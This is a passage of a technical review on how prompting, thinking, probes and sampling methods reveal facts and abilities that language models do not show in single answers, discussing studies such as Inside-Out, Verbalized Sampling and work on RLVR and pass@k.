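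Guesses are not spread evenly across the possible answers, so these questions are only partly protected against lucky guesses. A few large record labels are probably better guesses than the rest, and a book's title may reveal its language and period. The earlier *Inside-Out* experiments, which used the same four relations, give some direct evidence that luck is limited: for 56% of the questions, even 1,000 answers did not include a right one. SimpleQA-Verified offers less protection because some of its answers are years.

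The model gets the same number of attempts with thinking on or off, so lucky guesses can explain the gap between the two modes only if thinking makes the guesses better or more varied. Thinking quite likely does make them more varied, since each run may bring up different candidates, and this could widen the gap at large $k$. But variety alone would not make the first answer right more often, and thinking also raised pass@1. Comparing the two modes on Cover@τ at a threshold such as 10% would be a better test, because a model that gets a hard-to-guess name right in one attempt out of ten is probably not guessing at random.

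### Filler text in place of thinking

Thinking might help simply because it is long. A model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, and at each token it can use results computed at earlier ones. Extra tokens therefore allow more computation before the model answers, even if they contain nothing useful.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written this text. Compared with having thinking off, this raised pass@1 by 5.6 points on SimpleQA-Verified, to 26.2%, and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, to 55.4%.

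Some of this gain could come from the thinking mode itself, since the model might perform better in that mode if most of its training used it. To check this, the researchers also ran the model in thinking mode with a single "Let me think." Repeating the sentence worked consistently better than using it once, which is good evidence that the extra computation helps. Adding more filler stopped helping beyond a certain length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens, with some fluctuation, and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

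One of their questions was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the right year, with thinking on. Its thinking contained no relevant facts, only a restatement of the question and plans for a web search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong year with the single sentence. The example fits the explanation, but a model choosing at random between two neighboring years could easily have produced the same results.

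Filler never matched real thinking across the full range of $k$, but it seems to provide most of what thinking adds to a single answer. This comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary thinking, 27.9% correct on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, come from another part of the paper and leave out 25 and 39 questions respectively. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to the facts it contains, but their evidence for this is better for pass@k over many samples than for the one answer a user normally sees.

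### Keeping only the recalled facts

In its reasoning on these questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash tended to list possible answers, describe searches to run, and recall facts about the subject. It rarely produced a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling facts about the subject helped the model recall the answer. They call this effect factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier for a person to remember.

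To isolate the effect, the researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed facts that repeated the question and any statement that linked the question to the right answer or to the answer the model had given. With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash then received the question and the remaining facts. In a control condition, it received, in place of the facts, a sentence stating that the context contained no factual information, repeated to about the same total length.

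The facts did much better than the control and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. They did even better when the researchers inserted them where the model's thinking normally goes. On EntityQuestions, the short list in that position worked as well as the full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it gave the wrong name, Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement naming the tenth king and gave the other facts back to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly, but when given the control text, it named the seventh king. As with the digits of π, the model could continue a sequence more easily than it could recall a single item by its position.

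The filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer if they did not connect it to the question. A model might therefore pick the answer out of the list without recalling anything. To address this, the researchers repeated the test with a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but was still well above that of the control text.

Even that filter cannot exclude inference, because a list of facts about a book may narrow down its author. Also, if the model thought of the right author early on, many of the facts that followed may have been about that author. Giving those facts back would help the model find the answer again, but would not explain how it found the answer the first time. A cleaner test would use facts written by a model that could not answer the question, or facts written before any candidate came up.

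A plain list of facts in a chat prompt brought out many answers that the question alone did not, so the effect does not require encyclopedia prose. Much of the success of RECITE and GenRead may come from the related facts in their passages rather than from the genre.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

Some of the facts a model writes down for itself will be fabrications. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts from all 100 runs of thinking on each question. They excluded runs that contained no facts or whose facts the checker could not judge. They called a run clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong.

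| Questions | Right answers after clean thinking | Right answers after thinking with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions. A model that knows little about an obscure singer is likely to get both her biography and her record label wrong, even if the first error doesn't cause the second. The researchers also compared runs with hallucinated and clean thinking on the same question, using questions with at least ten runs of each kind. They plotted the rate of right answers after hallucinated thinking against the rate after clean thinking and fitted a line. If hallucination had no effect, the slope would be one. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which suggests a much smaller effect than the pooled figures do.

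Even those slopes are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the rates come from as few as ten runs, and random error in the rates for clean thinking would flatten the fitted line even if false facts did no harm. The comparison also can't establish causation, because a run that starts with the wrong candidate may produce false facts and then a wrong answer without the facts having caused the error. Replacing a single true fact with a false one and letting the model answer again would test directly whether false facts cause wrong answers.

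Another weakness is that the checker had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some true but obscure facts may have counted as false. The researchers checked ten facts marked correct and ten marked incorrect and agreed with every label, but ten facts marked incorrect are too few to rule out a modest error rate. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, a check of ten would still find no errors about 35% of the time.

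Gekhman and colleagues then estimated how much a system would gain by choosing among runs of thinking. Keeping only runs that stated facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring every fact to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. These figures come from a simulation that used web search to check the facts, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. The researchers see more promise in using such checks during training to reward thinking that states true facts, so that the model would not need search to answer users' questions.

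## Facts a model recognizes but does not generate

Most of the evidence so far comes from answers that a model writes. But a model might rank an answer above every alternative when someone supplies it, yet never write it unprompted. The multiple-choice results on reverse questions suggested this. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) measured it directly by comparing the knowledge shown in a model's output with the knowledge a classifier can read from its internal states.

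### Counting pairs of answers

They define knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ the score of answer $a$. Knowledge of the question is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\#\{(a,w) \in A \times W : S(q,a) > S(q,w)\}}{|A|\,|W|}$$

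Suppose the question is where Oasis first played. The correct answers "the Boardwalk" and "Boardwalk club" score 0.9 and 0.5, and three wrong clubs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. "The Boardwalk" outscores all three wrong answers and "Boardwalk club" outscores two, so the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs and $K_q = 5/6$, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an average $K_q$ of 0.5. The researchers treat a $K_q$ of 1, where every correct answer outscores every wrong one, as perfect knowledge.

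The measure compares only answers to the same question. If it pooled answers to different questions, a classifier could do well just by detecting which subjects the model is familiar with.

The researchers tested three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, self-verification, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct (A) or incorrect (B), and took the probability of A relative to B.

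The internal score comes from the hidden state, the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes as it reads the question and answer. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. Hidden knowledge is then the classifier's advantage over the best external score, with each $K$ averaged over all the questions:

$$H = \overline{K}(\text{classifier}) - \max_{S \text{ external}} \overline{K}(S)$$

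Gekhman and colleagues count the gap $H$ as evidence only if it is clearly above zero. Nobody can try every external score, so a better one could still shrink the gap, and a better classifier could widen it.

### The gap in three models

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all trained to follow instructions. The questions covered the four hard-to-guess relations from EntityQuestions, such as a person's spouse or a product's manufacturer. For each question, the researchers collected one answer generated by picking the model's most probable token at each step, and 1,000 random samples at a temperature of 1. They added the benchmark's answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, marked the answers.

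The classifier beat every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its average $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and the average implies roughly 50% for Mistral.

Adding the right answer by hand puts output probability at a disadvantage, because an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples will usually be less probable than the wrong answers that did. Self-verification avoids this problem because the model sees each answer before rating it. This method was also the best external score in every comparison, so output probability's disadvantage does not explain the reported gaps.

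One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never produced the benchmark's answer, "Volvo Buses". Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Output probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, self-verification in five, and the classifier in all eight.

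Ranking all eight pairs correctly counts as perfect knowledge, but the classifier's highest score was only 0.465, so if it had been used to judge answers one at a time with a cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected all six. A much cruder rule, ranking answers higher if they repeat a word from the question, would also have ordered every pair correctly.

### Right answers that never appeared

On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 samples. On 7.2% of questions, this happened and the model also gave the benchmark's answer a probability below 1%. Some of these answers would probably turn up in a larger sample, since 1,000 samples can easily miss an answer with a probability of 0.1%.

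Chance explains few of these cases if there are many wrong answers. The researchers' counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. Luck is more likely when the model produces few alternatives. With four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five.

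The next table shows how often each way of choosing among the samples gave a right answer, averaged over the three models.

| Method of choosing an answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, after adding the right answer if missing | 32.0% |
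| A right answer whenever the samples include one | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the classifier instead of by output probability gained only 1.4 points, and half a point for Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$. A large gap in ranking therefore did not lead to many more correct answers when the classifier had to choose from what the model generated. Adding the correct answers the model had not generated gained another 8.3 points, but users can only do this if they already know those answers.

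In practice, drawing more samples from one prompt may never bring out a fact. When the right answer's probability $p$ is tiny, pass@k is roughly $kp$ for any practical number of samples $k$, so a new framing that makes the answer 100 times as probable raises pass@k about as much as drawing 100 times as many samples. *Inside-Out* gives a reason to look for such a framing, provided that the classifier really detects stored facts, but it does not show that one exists for these questions.

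### What the classifier may be reading

The classifier could not simply have learned the tested facts during its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, removed any that also appeared in the test, and checked the spouse questions for the same couple with the names swapped. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well, which suggests that the classifier relies more on a general signal than on memorized names.

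They also tried to keep the classifier from learning to detect familiar questions instead of correct answers. This could have happened if the right answers in its training data had come from questions the model knew and the wrong answers from questions it didn't. They therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly with its most probable tokens. They paired each of these correct answers with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 2. The researchers explain this design but did not test whether the alternatives would have caused the problems they feared.

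The classifier could have learned two cues other than correctness. The correct examples were the answers the model was most likely to give, so the classifier might have learned to recognize high output probability. That cannot explain the results for answers the model never generated, because their output probability was tiny. The second cue is harder to rule out, because every correct example matched the benchmark's answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. The classifier might partly have learned what a well-formed benchmark answer looks like, and the answers that the researchers later added by hand had exactly that form. A useful control would be to add an answer that is correct for a different question, such as the name of another person's spouse, and measure how often the classifier ranks it first.

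Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how misleading surface cues can be. They asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument, then tried to predict whether each conclusion was right. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten features of the visible text, including its length and format, predicted this better than classifiers trained on hidden states. The features scored 0.947 and the classifiers 0.818, where the score is the chance that a random right conclusion ranks above a random wrong one. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them easy to identify from the text alone. Names of spouses and record labels offer fewer such clues, but the same check would be easy to run on them.

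One criticism of claims about "hidden" knowledge is that most of it is already present in the output probabilities. In one test, Qwen3-0.6B judged whether 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 88.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a classifier on its hidden states. Raising the score difference required for a "YES" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect. For a model with 8 billion weights, the classifier's advantage shrank to 0.8 points.

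A bad cutoff cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and $K$ depends only on the order. The self-verification score also ranks answers by the difference between two output scores, as Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the classifier still beat it. Other results from Villuri and colleagues suggest that the gap may be overstated. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, some larger models ranked valid and invalid conclusions in almost exactly the wrong order. *Inside-Out* used the letters A and B for self-verification. Its models were not reversing the letters, since self-verification was the best external score, but asking for yes or no might have worked better. Villuri and colleagues used artificial puzzles and models of up to 8 billion weights, so they did not test how much of the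 gap in factual recall would disappear.

Even a classifier that ignores surface cues may detect something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that draw on a real association, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago when a model says he was born there, from those that don't, such as a birthplace given for someone the model knows nothing about. They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the output changed. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated answers but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones, where 0.5 is chance.

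Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, true or not. A classifier that detected only how strongly names are associated could rank an actor's husband first because his name often appears beside hers, but it could rank a co-star above him if the co-star's name appears more often. A correct answer would then show that the model had stored an association between the couple's names, but not necessarily the fact that they are married.

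The result in *Inside-Out* may not extend far beyond the four relations on which its classifier was both trained and tested. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that such classifiers do not transfer reliably to very different tasks. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) adds that finding information in a hidden state does not show how the model uses it. The classifier may combine numbers that the model never combines when it writes an answer.

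### A high rank is not yet knowledge

A simpler way to look for unexpressed knowledge is to inspect the tokens ranked just below a model's top choice. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted how often the right answer was among the $k$ most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, they report that Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions and in the top five for 57.9%. They take the difference as a sign that the model stores knowledge it doesn't express.

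The second figure does not match the paper's appendix, where the top-five rate is 48.3% for the most popular subjects and lower for the rest. The scoring rule is a bigger problem. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "basis" would count for "Oasis". Even for the first-choice token, the 17.2% hit rate is well above the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 9.8% on the most popular subjects. With the top 100 tokens, the small model Qwen2-1.5B scored 75.3% on those subjects, but it answered only 1.2% of the questions correctly and is unlikely to have known three-quarters of the answers.

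Stricter matching would not fully solve the problem. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while giving "Olympia" a high probability. A model that knew only the names of the state's larger cities might do the same. When a question has only a few plausible answers, the top five will often include the right one by chance. An experimenter could estimate this effect by counting how often the top five for one question contain the answer to another question of the same type. *Inside-Out* gives stronger evidence because its perfect cases require the right answer to beat every wrong candidate. A single right answer ranked second out of five would score 0.75 rather than a perfect 1.

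Tao and colleagues also ran a more direct test. Their prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", and one of its two worked examples gave that answer to a question about an invented country. Like Sabeti's "yo be real", this option took probability away from actual answers. When they removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens and had the model continue from the most probable remaining token, accuracy on the most popular subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, but barely changed for Mistral-7B. The prompt was therefore suppressing some correct answers, but in Llama-3-8B far fewer than the top-five rate suggests.

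### Recall that depends on context

Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question whether internal measurements reliably show that a model has stored a fact. They suspect that the model would state some seemingly hidden facts in the right context.

*Inside-Out* leaves open the possibility that a different framing would get the model to generate more of these facts. All 1,000 samples for a question came from the same prompt, which told the model to return only the answer. The model could not write an introduction, list related facts or think first. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to optimize the prompt, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do much better. In *Thinking to Recall*, thinking improved results on the same relations, which shows that direct answers can understate what a model can produce.

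Internal measurements may also depend on context. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested how well classifiers could separate true statements from false ones after rewording. The classifiers did worse as the statements became less similar to the models' training data, for every type of classifier, model and dataset in the study. A classifier can therefore miss a stored fact for some of the same reasons that a plain question fails to elicit it.

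An experimenter could test the two accounts by comparing the 9% of questions where the classifier ranked the right answer first but the model never generated it with questions where the classifier ranked the right answer low. The experimenter would ask both groups of questions again, either with the encyclopedia passage restored or after the model has written related facts. If right answers increase much more in the first group, the classifier was probably detecting facts that a better prompt can elicit. If both groups improve equally, the classifier's high scores were probably a response to something else, such as the form of the answers.

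## Asking for several answers instead of one

The prompt in *Inside-Out* asked for a single answer. If a model strongly favors one reply to such a prompt, most samples repeat it. A prompt can instead request several different answers at once, so that less typical ones can appear. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one every time, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. When the model is asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different jokes, none of which is the mugging joke.

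### Why an assistant repeats itself

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. Base models vary their output much more, so post-training must cause most of the narrowing.

In one common form of post-training, people rate or compare answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the base model. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the rating of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as its true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

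$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

The best balance between rating and penalty has a known form. It multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The bonus then becomes an extra power of the base probability:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

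If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Any $\alpha$ above zero makes $\gamma$ greater than one, which favors the answers that were already most probable.

Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$, squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each square by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\gamma = 4$, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The chance that ten samples include the third joke falls from 89% in the base model to 67% at $\gamma = 2$ and 20% at $\gamma = 4$.

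To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but part of the effect may be a preference for clearer writing, which a correctness rating would miss. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they don't measure the size of $\gamma$.

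Typicality bias may not be the main cause of the collapse either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, after each stage of its training. Their score subtracts the average similarity between pairs of texts from 100%. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before any training on preferences, although some of the base model's variety may have been incoherent text. *PRISM* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to post-training data and learned weights as well as to sampling settings.

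### Requesting a list with probabilities

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues use a prompt such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". They argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes resembles the range of jokes in the training text. They compared this prompt with requests for a single response and requests for a plain list, keeping the total number of responses the same. The table gives averages over the models they tested.

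| Task and measure | Single requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Questions with many right answers, share of them given | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| SimpleQA, top answer right | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| SimpleQA, at least one of five right | 43.0% | 43.8% | 44.8% |

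By an automatic measure, lists with probabilities were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single responses, and plain lists achieved 59–89% of that gain. Human raters saw almost no gain from plain lists for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so plain lists produced nearly all of the improvement.

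The prompt can lower the quality of smaller models' output. A judge model's average score for GPT-4.1-mini's poems fell from 61.1 to 56.5, although the average across all models barely changed. The method also helped with practical tasks. Models that used it to simulate people in conversations about charity chose donations closer to those of real participants. Small models fine-tuned on 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks when the problems came from lists with probabilities, compared with 34.3% for plain lists and 30.6% for single requests.

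A later comparison casts doubt on the need to ask for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did no better than a prompt asking for all the answers. With 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the simpler prompt and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. Most of this difference seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a version placed there that didn't ask for probabilities scored only 76.3%. For Llama 8B, coverage was 92.4% with the simpler prompt and 89.3% with the original.

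One set of factual questions had 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. A hundred single answers included, on average, only 10% of the right ones. Models that can list most of the states on request were repeating a few of them, and anyone who saw only the single answers might have badly underestimated what the models knew. Much of the improvement from asking for a list comes from discouraging repetition. About 96% of the listed answers were right, compared with nearly all of the single ones.

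On a sample of 300 SimpleQA questions, which have one right answer each, the method raised scores by less than two points. Asking the model to think first, without requesting a list, raised the two SimpleQA scores by 3.2 and 4.3 points. These results support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method doesn't reduce factual accuracy, but they give little reason to expect that a user who wants the name of one club will get it by asking for five candidates with probabilities.

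### What the stated probabilities describe

The probabilities a model states for a list of jokes need not match how often it gives each joke when asked for only one. In the coffee example, the five listed jokes had stated probabilities between 0.07 and 0.18, but none appeared in the five replies to requests for a single joke.

The probabilities a model gives for its answers might reflect how often those answers appear in its training text. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude-4-Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The two distributions were close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). But how often a state's name appears on the web does not indicate whether it is the correct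 answer to a particular question.

Later evidence on stated probabilities varies by model. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared them with frequencies over repeated responses. GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were overconfident and its frequencies were more accurate, but GPT-5.4-nano's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its frequencies, meaning that they matched its accuracy more closely. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking for a full distribution improved calibration on several sets of questions but worsened it for Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses stated distributions only to test whether a model's output is stable, and notes an argument that reading the token probabilities directly is more faithful. Anyone using stated probabilities as confidence scores should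 first check them on questions with known answers.

### More samples from the base model

Asking for several answers changes the prompt, but an experimenter can also keep the prompt the same and change how many samples to draw or how to draw them. These experiments test the broader claim that ordinary sampling hides abilities as well as facts.

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to sample. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their reinforcement-trained versions, using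 the same prompts and sampling settings.

The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

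An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.01, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to problems like B, which the base model solves only rarely. During training, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right one. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight solutions per problem, as Yue and colleagues did in some experiments, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time.

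Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had simply become too repetitive. They raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large numbers of samples. A distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, beat the base model at every number of samples. This control shows that pass@k can detect when a model has gained abilities.

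Some of the gain on the first sample may come from framing. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and found that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Training makes a model more likely to write in the form of a proper solution, which can raise its score without improving its mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of worked examples can substantially change a base model's reasoning scores. On harder problems, where examples could restrict how long the model reasoned, its developers left them out and drew many samples instead. Two other recent base models could also solve difficult problems this way, even when successes were rare.

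### The case that training adds abilities

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a right answer and correct reasoning, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained version on five mathematics benchmarks, using a smaller model to check each solution several times. The trained model kept high scores even when the reasoning had to pass every check. The study takes this as evidence that training rewards sound reasoning as well as right answers, but says the effect does not necessarily extend beyond the training problems.

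Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses, and read some of the solutions themselves. They chose school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these. The base model used correct reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the base model did so on five of six and the trained model on four of six. These samples are small, but a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, so the programming results are also evidence against luck. Lucky answers may exaggerate the base models' lead in mathematics, but they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

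Dragoi and colleagues found that the ranking of reinforcement-learning methods changed when they required a minimum share of right answers instead of scoring the first attempt.

Training sometimes does raise pass@k at every k tested. *Table-R1* (2025) reports this for several models on two benchmarks of questions about tables. However, the comparison stops at 32 samples, and some of Yue and colleagues' base models overtook their trained versions only after that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when the problems follow a planned order. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account in which training can both shrink and expand the set of problems a model solves.

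The evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning never adds abilities. Yue and colleagues tested particular methods on models of modest size, and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually surpass the base model. Drawing 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@k slightly. Some of their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions is also weak. In one test, the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own most typical ones, but the test used only two problems.

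### A different way of sampling

Pass@k can show that a base model sometimes succeeds, but someone who doesn't know the answer still has to find the right sample among hundreds of wrong ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to get better single answers from a base model without training it or checking its answers. They sample whole texts after raising each text's probability to a power $\gamma$, usually 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute repetitive jokes to this same operation.

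Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power is different from lowering the temperature, which applies the power to one token at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a text can begin with $a$, which has one continuation, or with $b$, which has three. The text beginning with $a$ has a probability of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives a total weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for $a$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ for $b$, so the text beginning with $a$ appears 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, so the same text appears only 31% of the time, down from 40%, even though it is the most probable text.

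Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The procedure extends the text by 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the current version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(x')^{\gamma}\, Q(x \mid x')}{P(x)^{\gamma}\, Q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

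where $Q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ as a rewrite of $x$. After ten such attempts, it extends the text again. The whole process generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, giving the percentage of single answers that were right.

| Model and method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
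|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Sharpened whole texts | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

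The method nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics for the Qwen model and beats it on programming. Low temperature alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gain on those two tests for both models. The largest margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on programming with Phi, is partly due to reinforcement learning having pushed that model below its starting score. Phi had also already undergone post-training, so the Qwen results are better evidence about base models.

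On MATH500, the sharpened sampler beat the reinforcement-trained Qwen model at every number of samples above one, and matched the base model at the largest number. So it made the base model's correct answers easier to reach without reducing the range of problems the model could solve. This supports the claim that ordinary sampling understates what small base models can do in one attempt, but doesn't rule out gains from longer or broader training.

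### Sharpening and recall

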